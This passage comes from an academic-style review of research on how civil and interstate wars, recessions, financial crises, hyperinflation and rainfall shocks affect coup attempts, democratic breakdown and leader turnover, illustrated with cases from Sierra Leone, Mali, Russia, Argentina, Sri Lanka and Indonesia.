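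Bell and Sudduth argue that war leads to more coup attempts, even though they are less likely to succeed, because it makes doing nothing more dangerous. Soldiers may die at the front, and officers may have no future if the rebels win, so a plot that looked reckless in peacetime can seem worth the risk. Consistent with this, they found a much higher risk of a coup when the rebels were strong enough to threaten the government's survival.

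A government fighting a civil war needs a strong army to defeat the rebels, but a stronger army is also better able to seize power. Keeping the army short of money and weapons may reduce that danger in peacetime, but during a civil war it can provoke a coup by soldiers who are losing.

Rebels of the Revolutionary United Front invaded Sierra Leone in March 1991 and quickly took much of the east and south. President Joseph Momoh did not pay or train his soldiers properly, and they had too few weapons, vehicles and radios. In April 1992 Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers who had seen the results at the front overthrew Momoh. In 1996, with the war still going on, Strasser was himself overthrown, this time by senior members of his junta, including the chief of the defense staff.

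Sudduth uses culpability to explain the difference. When a leader responsible for a war runs it badly, junior officers suffer most, and they can blame the leader because they had no part in the decision to fight. The leader's close colleagues share the blame, so they are reluctant to take over a losing war and answer for it themselves. A leader who came to power later, with no ties to the people in office when the war began, is freer to negotiate. But peace talks threaten the positions of that leader's associates, who are well placed to organize a coup. Sudduth's data on wartime coup attempts from 1989 to 2015 support both patterns.

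Earlier work suggested that leaders who were not to blame for a war could make peace fairly safely. Sudduth finds that they face a different set of plotters and no less risk. If this is right, ending a war can be as risky as continuing it.

### Mali and Burkina Faso

The order of events in Mali's 2012 coup is easy to get wrong. The army was already suffering losses before soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré (Powell 2017), so the coup cannot have caused all of them, though many commentators blamed it for the army's collapse in the north. Soldiers had also complained before the coup about the government's commitment to the war, though Touré denied that he had kept resources from them. The coup began without much planning when Touré tried to calm a mutiny at an army base.

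Mali and Burkina Faso each had two coups as the fighting continued. Malian colonels overthrew President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in August 2020. In May 2021 their leader, Assimi Goïta, by then vice president, removed the interim president. In Burkina Faso, where jihadist groups had taken over large rural areas, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew the elected president in January 2022 and blamed him for failing to stop them. Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Damiba that September, making much the same complaint about him.

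These cases fit Bell and Sudduth's finding about strong rebels well, but the argument about culpability less well. Goïta was the kind of insider expected to remove a leader who had not started the war. Damiba had not started his war either, yet a captain who commanded an artillery unit overthrew him. The five cases come from two neighboring countries with related insurgencies, and each coup may have made the next easier, so they are not independent evidence of the danger of civil war.

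Powell also notes that many leaders keep power, sometimes indefinitely, while civil war continues in part of their country. This is consistent with an 82% increase in yearly risk, because the risk is small to begin with.

### Why a foreign war is different

Wars between states seem to lower the risk of coups while they last. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, used hazard models to compare coup risk during and outside interstate conflict. The risk fell during long conflicts, and they found no evidence that interstate war raised it. They argue that such wars close off many of the ways elites plan and carry out coups.

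Distance probably helps explain why coup risk differs between foreign and civil wars. A foreign war keeps troops far from the capital, but in a civil war they may be fighting a day's drive from the presidential palace.

Officers may also have more reason to attempt a coup in a civil war than during an invasion. A coup during an invasion could hand the country to a foreign army, which would be a disaster for nearly everyone in the military. In a civil war, a new government might be able to offer the rebels a deal that the old one could not, and officers who are losing may see that as their best chance of survival.

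Countries that fight interstate wars may also differ from those that fight civil wars. A state that can keep up a long war against a neighbor probably has a more disciplined army than one that cannot control its own countryside, and it might have had fewer coups even without the war.

Talmadge and Piplani's result is consistent with the fate of leaders who lose, because the protection they found applies while the conflict continues, and the records show heavy losses among leaders in the year after a defeat. A ruler who is losing a foreign war may therefore be safer fighting on than making peace. Goemans concluded from earlier research on the First World War that this was why the leaders of both Germany and Russia kept fighting after they realized they were losing. According to Sudduth, culpable leaders in civil wars have a similar incentive, which helps explain why their soldiers sometimes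 decide that only a coup will end the war.

### Russia in 1917

Tsar Nicholas II took personal command of the Russian army in 1915, which made it hard to blame anyone else for its defeats. By early 1917 Russia had lost Poland and suffered enormous casualties, and its cities were short of bread and fuel. Yet no general had overthrown him in two and a half years of war, which is what we would expect if long foreign wars make coups harder.

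The revolution that ended Nicholas II's rule began in Petrograd, the capital, in March 1917 (February in the calendar Russia then used), when strikers and people protesting about bread filled the streets. Most of the experienced army was hundreds of miles away, and the garrison was mostly recruits and reservists who did not want to go to the front. Some units fired on the crowds, but others then mutinied and joined the protesters. Distance had kept front-line officers away from the palace, but it had also kept away the troops who might have defended it. The senior commanders then advised Nicholas to abdicate, and he did.

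Nicholas II was forcibly removed in wartime, but several of the measures used for other rulers would miss his removal or describe it oddly. Powell and Thyne leave popular uprisings out of their list of coups, so a study using their rules could count Russia as a country where war brought down the monarchy without causing a coup. A measure of removals in the year after a defeat would also miss him, because he fell before Russia left the war in March 1918. Goemans records what happened to a leader only up to one year after losing office, so Nicholas would count as jailed, not killed, because the Bolsheviks shot him 16 months after he abdicated. Chiozza and Goemans's records start in 1919, too late to include him or the German and Austrian emperors who lost their thrones in November 1918.

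The Provisional Government that replaced Nicholas II chose to continue the war, but its summer offensive collapsed. In September General Lavr Kornilov, the commander in chief, sent troops toward Petrograd in what looked like a coup attempt, though historians still argue about what he intended. Railway workers held up the trains, agitators talked to the soldiers, and the advance broke down before it reached the city.

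Two months later the Bolsheviks seized power, having promised to end the war. They had opposed it from the beginning, so they could accept terms that would have disgraced Nicholas or the Provisional Government. In the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk they gave up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces. The treaty helped drive their allies in government, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, to revolt a few months later, but the Bolsheviks stayed in power.

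## Recession, national income and the breakdown of democracies

Recessions are much more common than wars, so researchers have many more cases to study. They usually use a country panel, a table with one row for each country in each year. In a study of democratic breakdown, each row records whether the country's democracy ended that year and how much its economy grew the year before. Using the previous year's growth reduces the risk of mistaking a slump caused by a coup for the cause of that coup.

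### How much a recession raises the risk

The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his coauthors assembled the panel that much later work builds on. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* covers 135 countries from 1950, or from independence, to 1990, and counts 101 democratic regimes and 123 dictatorships. They classified doubtful cases as dictatorships.

In *Modernization* (1997), Przeworski and Limongi used this panel to compare recessions with years of growth. Democracies broke down after 19 of the 363 years in which income per head fell or stood still (5.2%) and after 20 of the 1,248 years in which it grew (1.6%). Breakdown was about 3.3 times as likely after a year without growth, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.1. *Democracy and Development* (2000), which Przeworski wrote with three coauthors, reports much the same contrast.

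The table below merges some of Przeworski and Limongi's income bands. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power. On this scale, Indonesia had about $2,000 per head in 1990, Czechoslovakia $4,100 and Spain $9,600.

| Income per head | Breakdowns after recession years | Rate | Breakdowns after growth years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 5 of 23 | 22% | 4 of 49 | 8% |
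| $1,001–2,000 | 7 of 84 | 8% | 7 of 161 | 4% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 5 of 82 | 6% | 7 of 252 | 3% |
| $4,001–7,000 | 2 of 67 | 3% | 2 of 274 | 0.7% |
| Above $7,000 | 0 of 107 | 0% | 0 of 512 | 0% |

Poor democracies were more likely to break down in any given year, and they also had more recessions. Income fell or stood still in 34% of the years in which democracies had incomes below $2,000, but in only 17% of the years in which they had incomes above $7,000. Differences in income therefore explain part of the gap between the breakdown rates of 5.2% after recessions and 1.6% after growth. If democracies in recession had broken down at the same rate as growing democracies in the same income band, about 8 breakdowns would have followed recessions. There were 19, so the relative risk among countries with similar incomes was about 2.3.

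Przeworski and Limongi found that one year of falling income was enough to raise the risk of democratic breakdown, and that growth in earlier years made no further difference. They saw no sign that booms were dangerous. Democracies growing faster than 5% a year broke down at a rate of 1.3%, against 1.7% for those growing more slowly. *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival* (2001) also notes that Olson's warning about rapid growth has found less support than the warning about recessions.

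### The record since 1903

Przeworski's panel starts in 1950, so it misses the Depression of the 1930s, which Krishnarajan considers probably the most destabilizing economic crisis in modern history. Andersen and Krishnarajan (2018) included it in *Economic Crisis, Bureaucratic Quality and Democratic Breakdown* by following democracies from 1903 to 2010, and they counted 73 breakdowns. They treat a country as in crisis from when its income falls below a record high until it regains that level, provided this takes at least three years. By that rule, the United States was still in crisis in 1936, when its economy grew by 13%, because it had not yet made up the losses of the early 1930s. In countries where democracy broke down at least once, such a crisis multiplied the odds of breakdown by about 3.4, with a range from 1.4 to 8.2.

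According to Krishnarajan, few regimes broke down as a direct result of the 2008 crisis, though satisfaction with democracy fell sharply in many Western countries. Following Huntington, he also thinks the long boom after the Second World War contributed to breakdowns in Latin America, Africa and Asia while stabilizing most of the West. Przeworski and Limongi found evidence against this: rapid growth destabilized neither democracies nor dictatorships.

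The effect of a recession may also depend on who is in government. One possible reason is that wealthy people who expect a left-wing government to raise their taxes have more to gain from removing it, and they have less to lose from a coup during a recession. Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile fell to a coup during an economic crisis in 1973. But Denmark's democracy survived the Depression of the 1930s under a Social Democrat, Thorvald Stauning.

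### Whether wealth protects democracy

In Przeworski and Limongi's panel, no democracy broke down in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level. Of 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 broke down.

Przeworski and Limongi offer a possible explanation. Groups that compete for a share of national income can accept the results of elections or fight to take everything. In a rich country, the extra income would mean less to people because they already live well, and the damage from fighting would take longer to repair. Fighting is therefore more tempting in a poor country.

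They argue that this protection accounts for most of the link between wealth and democracy, even if development does not create democracies. Above $5,000, 5.7% of dictatorships became democracies each year, while 0.2% of democracies broke down. If those rates continued, about 96% of countries at that level would eventually be democracies, because so few democracies would break down.

There is less evidence on rich democracies in recessions than these totals suggest. If the true risk of breakdown were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no breakdowns in 736 years. Only 107 of the years above $7,000 followed a recession, and over 107 years a risk as high as 2.8% a year would give the same chance of seeing none. Rich democracies were clearly very safe in ordinary years, but these figures can't rule out a substantial risk in a bad recession.

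In 2008 Daron Acemoglu and three coauthors challenged the idea that higher income itself protects democracy. They used fixed effects to compare each country only with itself, and found that countries did not become more democratic as they grew richer. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues then found in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* that income did not affect the chance of moving to or from democracy either. They think events at critical moments in the past put some countries on a path to both prosperity and democracy, and others on a path to neither. If they are right, becoming richer would not necessarily make a poor democracy less likely to break down.

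The disagreement is partly about which comparisons to trust. The standard fixed-effects model for yes-or-no outcomes cannot use data from a country whose democracy never broke down, because such a country has no breakdown years to compare with the others. Andersen and Krishnarajan had 3,858 country-years, but this kind of model could use only 1,545. If wealth almost always prevents democracies from breaking down, the model excludes much of the best evidence for that effect. But if Sweden's history made it both rich and democratic, the survival of its democracy should not count as evidence that wealth protects democracy.

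Andersen and Krishnarajan found no clear link between income and democratic breakdown within countries, but their estimates are too imprecise to settle much. The 95% range for a doubling of income runs from cutting the odds of breakdown by about two thirds to roughly quadrupling them.

Carles Boix replied to Acemoglu and his coauthors, finding that a link from income to democracy reappeared when the data went back before the Second World War. According to *Democracy, Development and the International System*, income alone correctly predicts whether a country was a democracy in 76% of postwar country-years, 85% of those between the wars and 91% of those before the First World War. Few countries were democracies before 1914, so a guess of "not a democracy" would usually have been right, which makes the last figure less impressive. Prediction across countries also can't show whether wealth or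 history made them democratic.

### Fragile democracies among safe ones

In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, Svolik distinguishes consolidated democracies, which face practically no risk of breakdown, from fragile ones that have survived so far because of favorable circumstances. An average risk of breakdown can hide this difference. Researchers cannot directly observe which type a democracy is, so his model estimates the probability that it is consolidated and, if it is not, its yearly risk of breakdown.

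Suppose that 50 of 100 new democracies are consolidated and face no risk of breakdown, while the other 50 each face a 10% risk every year. The average risk in the first year is 5%. After 20 years, only about six of the fragile democracies remain among 56 survivors, and the average risk has fallen to 1.1%. No country has become safer, but an observer who saw only the average might conclude that democracies grow safer with age. If a recession then doubled the risk in fragile democracies, each would face an additional risk of ten percentage points, but the average across all survivors would rise by only about one point.

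Svolik found that a democracy's income, its type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that preceded it helped determine whether it consolidated. These factors did not affect when a fragile democracy fell, but recessions did. This could reconcile some of the evidence on income and growth, since wealth would help determine which democracies were vulnerable to breakdown, and recessions when it happened.

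### Why the studies disagree

The even split Krishnarajan found in the literature combines studies of several outcomes, and those on democratic breakdown agree more than the rest. Of the ten he discusses, seven found that a recession lasting a year or two raised the risk of breakdown. Two found an effect only for recessions lasting three or five years, and one, by Jan Teorell, found that the effect disappeared when a few influential cases were excluded. Studies of coups were much more divided. Four found a clear effect, five did not, and one found an effect only under certain conditions.

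Ten studies of democratic breakdown reuse many of the same events, so they are not independent tests. This makes Teorell's result a serious worry. Argentina alone accounted for four of the nine breakdowns above $3,000 in Przeworski and Limongi's panel.

The choice of model also affects the estimates. Andersen and Krishnarajan estimate that a slump more than triples the odds of breakdown, but this estimate is based only on countries where democracy broke down at least once.

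They also ran a simpler model that could include the democracies that never broke down. In that model, a slump made no difference to the risk of breakdown on average, with a range of only 1.4 percentage points less risk to 1.0 point more. Adding many safe democracies should shrink the average effect, but probably not to zero. The effect of a slump is therefore less certain for a typical democracy than for a fragile one.

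### Competent officials and badly timed elections

Krishnarajan suspects that many studies disagree because they look for a single effect when the effect depends on the country. Andersen and Krishnarajan tested whether one country characteristic, the quality of the civil service, changes the effect, using V-Dem's expert ratings of how rigorous and impartial public officials were in each country and year.

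| Quality of the bureaucracy | Yearly risk outside a crisis | Yearly risk in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom tenth of the range | 9% | 25% |
| Bottom quarter of the range | 6% | 14% |
| Median | 3% | 5% |
| High | 1–2% | 1–2% |

These are the average risks the model predicts at each level. Good bureaucracies did not seem to shorten slumps, but countries with good bureaucracies had fewer anti-government protests during a slump. This fits the idea that competent officials get help to the people who need it and spread the losses more fairly.

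Andersen and Krishnarajan contrast South Korea with Ecuador. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, skilled officials in Seoul warned President Kim Dae-jung about failing banks and advised him to have a state company buy their bad loans. In Ecuador, President Jamil Mahuad faced a banking crisis with a politicized administration that had lost many experienced officials. Indigenous groups organized mass protests, and junior officers joined them in overthrowing him in early 2000.

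V-Dem's experts score past decades knowing what happened, so they may rate officials lower in a democracy that collapsed. The result still held when Andersen and Krishnarajan accounted for corruption, judicial accountability and how democratic the country already was. In a policy brief, V-Dem distinguishes this administrative capacity from coercive capacity, the ability to control territory and deploy an army. Coercive capacity could help or harm a democracy in a slump, because an army that can put down a revolt can also carry out a coup.

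The timing of elections may matter as well. Krishnarajan and Lasse Rørbæk studied 128 countries that held at least minimally competitive elections between 1952 and 2013. Elections held during an economic crisis raised the risk of a coup attempt for the next two or three years, while elections held in good times lowered it. In democracies, the extra risk seemed to come from protests, which can show plotters that few people will defend the government. In autocracies, it seemed to come from repression, which makes a ruler more dependent on the army.

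Krishnarajan found that elections held in bad economic times in Western Europe between 1976 and 2012 lowered satisfaction with democracy for about three years, but no democracy there broke down. Some of the causation may run the other way, because governments already in trouble sometimes have to call early elections.

### Failures and survivors between the wars

The best-known cases come from the 1920s and 1930s, when about half of Europe's democracies broke down. Przeworski and Limongi roughly estimated income per head when democracy fell in four of them: $1,814 in Italy in 1922, $1,974 in Finland in 1930, $1,474 in Germany in 1933 and $1,825 in Austria in 1934. After 1950, democracies at that income level had about an 8% chance of breaking down in each year of recession. If the same rate had applied between the wars, a four-year slump would have brought a 29% chance of breakdown, so most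 democracies would still have survived.

Krishnarajan lists 17 democracies that survived the interwar period, including Belgium, Costa Rica, Czechoslovakia, Ireland and the United States. He also includes Finland, although Przeworski and Limongi date the end of its democracy to 1930, the year far-right pressure led parliament to outlaw the Communists. With so few cases, reclassifying one country can noticeably change the result.

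Income does not separate the democracies that failed from those that survived very well. Germany was richer than Czechoslovakia, whose democracy lasted until Hitler began to dismember the country in 1938. Bureaucratic quality does not fully explain the difference either, because Germany's civil service was known for its competence. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that the state's inability to keep order set the failed democracies apart more than public hostility to democracy did. German governments were already ruling by emergency decree before Hitler took office.

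The Depression also cannot explain every failure. Italy's democracy fell seven years before the crash of 1929, in the turmoil after the First World War. An earlier breakdown does not make another inevitable. Argentina, the great exception in Przeworski and Limongi's panel, stayed a democracy through a severe recession from 1999 to 2002.

### Recent breakdowns

Newer work mostly supports the view that rich democracies last. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay based on breakdowns and survivals from 1920 to 2019, concludes that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure if their wealth comes from industry rather than from oil or minerals. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) found that inequality was among the strongest predictors of where democracy erodes, even in rich and long-established democracies. National income may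 give some protection, but a country's average income does not measure how that income is shared.

*Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) separates democratic breakdowns caused by elected leaders from those caused by coups, and finds that the two risks have different causes and change differently as a democracy ages. A recession effect estimated when coups were common might therefore be a poor guide to a period when more of the danger comes from elected leaders.

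Economic crises can also help incumbents. In *Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within*, Knutsen and Djuve examined more than 2,000 regimes, both democracies and dictatorships, from 1789 to 2018. They found that crises made people inside the government more likely to change the regime, for instance through a self-coup. They found no systematic link between crises and liberalizing reforms, which counts against the expectation that frightened rulers will often liberalize.

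Growth by itself seems to be a weak warning sign of coups. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, an LSE study by master's students, used data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 and found that the military's influence in government predicted coups far better than growth, inflation or poverty did. The students suggest that a downturn is dangerous mainly when it weakens institutions or leaves a government unable to pay its soldiers. Recessions could still help cause coups even if growth predicts them poorly, because a recession might matter a great deal in the few countries where the army is already powerful.

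*Democracy in Decline*, which covers 169 countries from 1999 to 2023, estimates how democratic breakdown affects the economy. If investors leave before a democracy collapses, the approaching breakdown may already have reduced growth in the previous year, which would make the recession look like more of a cause than it was.

The United States is now the hardest test of the idea that wealth protects democracy. In its *Democracy Report 2025* (2025), V-Dem asked whether a breakdown was developing there. *Liberal democracy suffers its great leap backward* (Hartwich, 2026) reports that the country's score on V-Dem's index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. This decline did not amount to a breakdown. The American economy grew throughout those years, so a forecast based on recession and national income would have put the risk close to zero.

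## Default, bank failure, currency collapse and hyperinflation

Financial crises are easier to date than recessions. A government misses a debt payment on a particular day, and a currency can lose a quarter of its value in weeks. Researchers can therefore use an event study. They measure how often a new leader takes over within a set period after a crisis, such as six months, and compare that rate with the rate in all other periods of the same length.

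Most of these studies count every change of leader, including those at scheduled elections. A higher rate of turnover after a crisis may therefore mean only that voters removed a government they blamed for it, which is how a democracy is supposed to work.

### After a currency crash

In *Contractionary Currency Crashes in Developing Countries*, Frankel (2005) identified 188 currency crashes in 103 countries between 1971 and 2003. A devaluation counted as a crash if it was at least 25% over 12 months, it was clearly faster than in the year before, and there had been no other crash in the previous three years.

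Within six months of a crash, 19.1% of countries had a new chief executive, compared with 11.6% in other six-month periods. Over 12 months the figures were 27.1% and 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The added risk seems to have passed quickly, since about 10% of leaders who survived the first six months left in the next six, the same as in ordinary times.

The type of government seemed to matter. A new leader took over within a year after 36% of currency crashes in presidential democracies, 14% in parliamentary ones and 19% in dictatorships. Frankel doesn't give the usual rate of leadership change for each type, so the 19% could still be an increase for dictatorships, where leaders normally change less often.

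Frankel looked more closely at 24 crashes and lists 11 as having led to a new chief executive within a year. Only about four of the 11 were irregular removals. Argentine officers overthrew Isabel Perón and later pushed out Roberto Viola, one of their own generals. A coup removed Hugo Chávez in Venezuela in 2002, though he was back within about two days. In Sierra Leone, West African troops drove out a junta. By contrast, two Mexican presidents and one South Korean president left on schedule because they could not legally serve another term. In Syria and Lebanon, the prime minister changed but the president stayed. A study of "leader turnover" therefore mixes very different events. Frankel chose the 24 crashes partly for their newspaper archives, so the proportions may not hold for all 188.

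Elections also affect when currency crashes happen. The Belfer Center's *Election Devaluation Cycle* describes how governments may spend their foreign reserves to prop up the currency before a vote and devalue soon after it. Frankel cites a count in which 77% of devaluations in presidential democracies came within two years of a change of government. Because the year after such a devaluation will often have no scheduled election, an event study will understate how much voters mind. Uysal (2022), in *Exchange Rate Shocks and Election Outcomes*, avoids this problem by starting from the elections. In 1,578 legislative elections in 176 countries, incumbents who had presided over a currency shock were more likely to lose office after one term.

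### Default at home and abroad

A government can default on foreign creditors or on its own citizens, banks and pension funds. Lvovskiy and Shakhnov (2018), in *Political Responsibility for Different Crises*, compared these two kinds of default with other financial crises, using records of heads of state since 1875. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for election dates. The table shows the percentage-point change in the yearly chance that the head of state is replaced, with 95% confidence intervals.

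| Crisis | Same year | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Default on domestic debt | +34 (18 to 50) | +9 (−8 to 25) |
| Default on foreign debt | +5 (−6 to 16) | +2 (−9 to 13) |
| Banking crisis | +7 (0 to 13) | +10 (3 to 17) |
| Currency crash | +3 (−1 to 8) | 0 (−5 to 5) |
| Stock market crash | −2 (−7 to 3) | +5 (0 to 10) |
| Hyperinflation | no estimate | +1 (−7 to 9) |

If the ordinary chance of a new head of state were 20% a year, an increase of 34 percentage points would raise it to 54%. Lvovskiy and Shakhnov suggest that people care more about their own savings than about the state's budget. A default on foreign debt may even leave a government with more to spend at home.

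The estimate for domestic default is less reliable than it looks, because yearly data do not show whether the default or the change of leader came first. A leader who defaults in March and falls in June would be counted the same way as one who takes over in March and defaults in June. New leaders have a reason to default early, while they can still blame their predecessors, and PoliSciData's *Irregular Leaders Triple the Risk of Sovereign Default* summarizes evidence that leaders who seize power irregularly default more often. Lvovskiy and Shakhnov used more precise dates to check the order of events for foreign defaults, but had no such dates for domestic ones. Domestic defaults are also rare. Their source lists 83 in 200 years, compared with 306 foreign defaults.

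The result for foreign debt matches an earlier finding by Livshits, Phan and Trebesch (2014) that default did not make heads of state more likely to lose office. But the range in the table allows an increase of up to 16 points, so a moderate effect remains possible.

Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza examined 22 defaults by democracies between 1980 and 2003. The governing parties lost votes at the next election in 18 of the 19 cases with data, and their vote share fell by 16 percentage points on average. In 11 of the 22 cases, the chief executive changed in the year of the default or the year after. Borensztein and Panizza call this more than twice the normal rate, but they compare a window of up to two years with Frankel's one-year rate of 20.5%. At that rate, about 37% of countries would have a new leader after two years anyway, or eight of the 22. With so few cases, the difference between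 eight and 11 could easily be due to chance.

Their evidence on finance ministers is stronger. In an ordinary year, about 19% of countries replaced their representative at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), usually the finance minister. After a default the figure was 26%, and after a default on bonds it was 40%. Across all defaults, the increase was larger in dictatorships than in democracies, perhaps because a dictator can easily blame a minister and fire him, which may help the dictator stay in power.

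### After a banking crisis

Lvovskiy and Shakhnov's banking result has better support on timing. In their more frequent data, a banking crisis raised the chance of a new head of state by about ten percentage points in the following quarter. They convert this to 33% a year by assuming the same extra risk in all four quarters, but if it lasts for only one, the yearly effect is about ten points. Banking crises helped predict later changes of leader, although the evidence was fairly weak, and changes of leader did not predict banking crises. Central bank governors fared worse than heads of state, as their chance of being replaced rose by 22 points in the year after a crisis.

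The effect may also have grown over time. Jeffrey Chwieroth and Andrew Walter argue in *Financialization, wealth, and the changing political aftermaths of banking crises* that bank failures once threatened most people mainly through lost jobs and income, because few had much wealth to lose. As middle-class families acquired houses, pensions and investments, they began to expect governments to protect this wealth. They find that the political danger to incumbents has risen sharply, especially where institutional constraints stop a government from responding quickly. According to the Society of Professional Economists' review of their book, *The Wealth Effect*, Chwieroth and Walter date the era of low expectations to before 1945. Severe banking crises were rare in the decades that followed, so most of the evidence for the change comes from recent crises.

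A government that rescues failing banks can still lose office. In the Dominican Republic, a bailout after bank failures in 2003 doubled the public debt. The banking crisis led to President Hipólito Mejía's defeat by Leonel Fernández in the 2004 election. Fernández restructured the debt in 2005 and still won another term in 2008.

Chwieroth and Walter study whether governments keep office in democracies, where most turnover is regular. Lvovskiy and Shakhnov write that banking crises and domestic defaults also lead to irregular exits, but they do not estimate irregular exits separately. Controlling for election dates removes much of the scheduled turnover. The remaining exits include coups, but also resignations, lost confidence votes and revolts inside the ruling party.

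### Why coups follow a different pattern

Krishnarajan reran an influential study of coup attempts with several measures of economic crisis and found that long slumps and inflation crises were the most destabilizing. Debt, currency and banking crises had weaker effects.

This conflicts with the banking results less than it seems to, because coups are only a small part of leader turnover. Powell and Thyne list 227 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or about 2.5 per 100 country-years if the world had about 150 countries on average. A banking crisis that doubled that rate would add only 2.5 percentage points to turnover, a quarter of the ten that Lvovskiy and Shakhnov found. A crisis could also add all ten points through resignations and lost votes, without causing any coups.

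The samples probably differ too. Lvovskiy and Shakhnov's yearly crisis data come from a history of 66 countries, while Krishnarajan studied coups worldwide. A country needs a substantial banking system to have a serious banking crisis, and countries with large banking systems tend to be richer and to have fewer coups.

Bank failures can also cause the slumps that Krishnarajan found dangerous. If banks collapse one year and the economy stays depressed for the next five, a coup in the fourth year would count as evidence about slumps rather than bank failures. Lvovskiy and Shakhnov found that economic growth explained only part of the effect of banking crises on heads of state. But yearly growth may not capture the full effect of a slump, because it can be high in the middle of a long one, as it was in the United States in 1936.

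### Hyperinflation

Economists usually define hyperinflation as prices rising by at least 50% a month, which makes them about 130 times as high after a year. It generally begins when a government prints money to pay bills it cannot cover with taxes or loans. Savings become worthless, and wages lose much of their value before the next payday. Soldiers and police suffer too, unless the government finds another way to pay them.

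Lvovskiy and Shakhnov, unlike Krishnarajan, found that hyperinflation raised the chance of a new head of state a year later by only one percentage point. But they used a list of 442 episodes, and only several dozen in history meet the usual definition, so most of theirs must have been much milder. Their estimate is therefore weak evidence about the effect of true hyperinflation.

The political outcomes of hyperinflation have varied widely between countries. Germany had hyperinflation in 1923, and Hitler's attempt to seize power in Munich that November failed. German democracy survived for another nine years and ended after a long period of falling prices. In Bolivia in 1985 and Argentina in 1989, elected presidents left office early and handed over to elected successors. Peruvians elected an outsider, Alberto Fujimori, during the hyperinflation of 1990, and in 1992 he closed Congress with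 the army's support. A study that tracked outcomes for only one year would record Peru's regular change of president but miss this self-coup.

Robert Mugabe kept power in Zimbabwe through one of the worst hyperinflations ever recorded. He trailed in the first round of the 2008 presidential election, but his opponent withdrew from the second because of violence against opposition supporters. Mugabe's government had given senior officers farms and other privileges whose value did not depend on the local currency, and those officers did not remove him until 2017. His survival fits selectorate theory, which holds that leaders stay in power by rewarding the supporters they depend on.

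### Argentina, Sri Lanka and Indonesia

Argentina's crisis combined nearly everything in the table above. The government had kept the peso fixed at one US dollar since 1991, and by late 2001 the economy had been shrinking for about three years. On December 1 the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week to stop a run on the banks. Looting and protests spread, more than 30 people died, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on December 20. Congress chose Adolfo Rodríguez Saá, who announced a default and resigned a week later. Counting caretakers, five people held the presidency within two weeks. The last, Eduardo Duhalde, ended the fixed exchange rate in January 2002 and handed power to an elected president in 2003.

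Event studies can easily misread this sequence. De la Rúa fell before both the default and the devaluation, so a study window that starts at either event would exclude him. Frankel reports that both presidents in his closer sample who had personally ruled out a devaluation lost office within a year of one. They were Rodríguez Saá, who had resigned a week before the devaluation, and José López Portillo of Mexico, whose single term was ending anyway.

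Argentina's democracy survived partly because politicians kept following the rules of succession and the army, having ruled disastrously from 1976 to 1983, did not intervene. De la Rúa's resignation is hard to classify because it was lawful but forced by crowds.

Sri Lanka went through a similar crisis in 2022. The country had almost run out of foreign currency, and people queued for days to buy fuel. The government stopped paying its foreign debts in April. In July protesters stormed the residence of President Gotabaya Rajapaksa, who fled abroad and resigned by email. Parliament elected Ranil Wickremesinghe to finish the term, and voters replaced him in 2024. The protests had begun before the default, over shortages, power cuts and prices. The lack of foreign currency caused both these problems and the default, so Rajapaksa's fall is consistent with the finding that foreign defaults do not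 topple leaders.

Indonesia's whole regime fell. Suharto had ruled for three decades when the rupiah began to collapse in 1997, and an assembly full of his supporters gave him another term in March 1998. In May the government raised fuel prices, security forces shot four students dead at a protest, and riots in Jakarta killed more than a thousand people. Students occupied the parliament grounds, ministers deserted him, and he resigned on May 21. His vice president, B. J. Habibie, took over as the constitution required. He could not rely on Suharto's old alliances, and he called the free elections of 1999. The rupiah had lost a quarter of its value by October 1997, so Suharto's fall would be inside Frankel's 12-month window but outside the six-month one.

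The same crisis that hit Indonesia had different effects elsewhere in Asia. Thailand's prime minister resigned, and parliament chose a successor. South Korea's governing party lost a scheduled election. In Malaysia, Mahathir Mohamad restricted the movement of money across the border and dismissed his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, who soon went to prison. Mahathir stayed in office until he retired in 2003.

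## Rainfall, food prices and commodity prices as natural experiments

Researchers use droughts and changes in world commodity prices to find out whether a fall in income leads to conflict, coups and changes of regime. A government can bring on its own recession or default, but it cannot cause a drought or set the world price of coffee. These outside events change incomes in some countries and years but not in others, much as an experimenter might, so researchers call them natural experiments.

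### From rain to civil conflict

Most farms in sub-Saharan Africa depend on rain, and in the median country farmers irrigate only 1% of cropland. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used this dependence to study civil conflict in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. They counted a country as having a civil conflict in any year when fighting between its government and an organized opponent killed at least 25 people, which happened in 27% of country-years. Such conflicts do not necessarily bring down the government, but Bell and Sudduth found that coup attempts are more common during civil wars.

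When a country had 20% less rain than the year before, its economy grew by about 1 percentage point less, and the chance of conflict the next year was about 2.4 points higher. If rain affects conflict only through growth, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of growth on conflict, about 2.5 points of extra risk for each point of growth lost. The full model uses rain in two different years and gives almost the same answer. Lowering growth by five points raises the chance of conflict the next year by nearly 13 points, about half of the usual 27%.

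This calculation excludes changes in growth unrelated to rain. Miguel and colleagues also found that, as expected, growth in a given year was not related to the following year's rain.

But rain affects economic growth only weakly, even in Africa. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was 4.5, and researchers generally want at least 10. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a five-point fall in growth runs from about 2 to 24 points.

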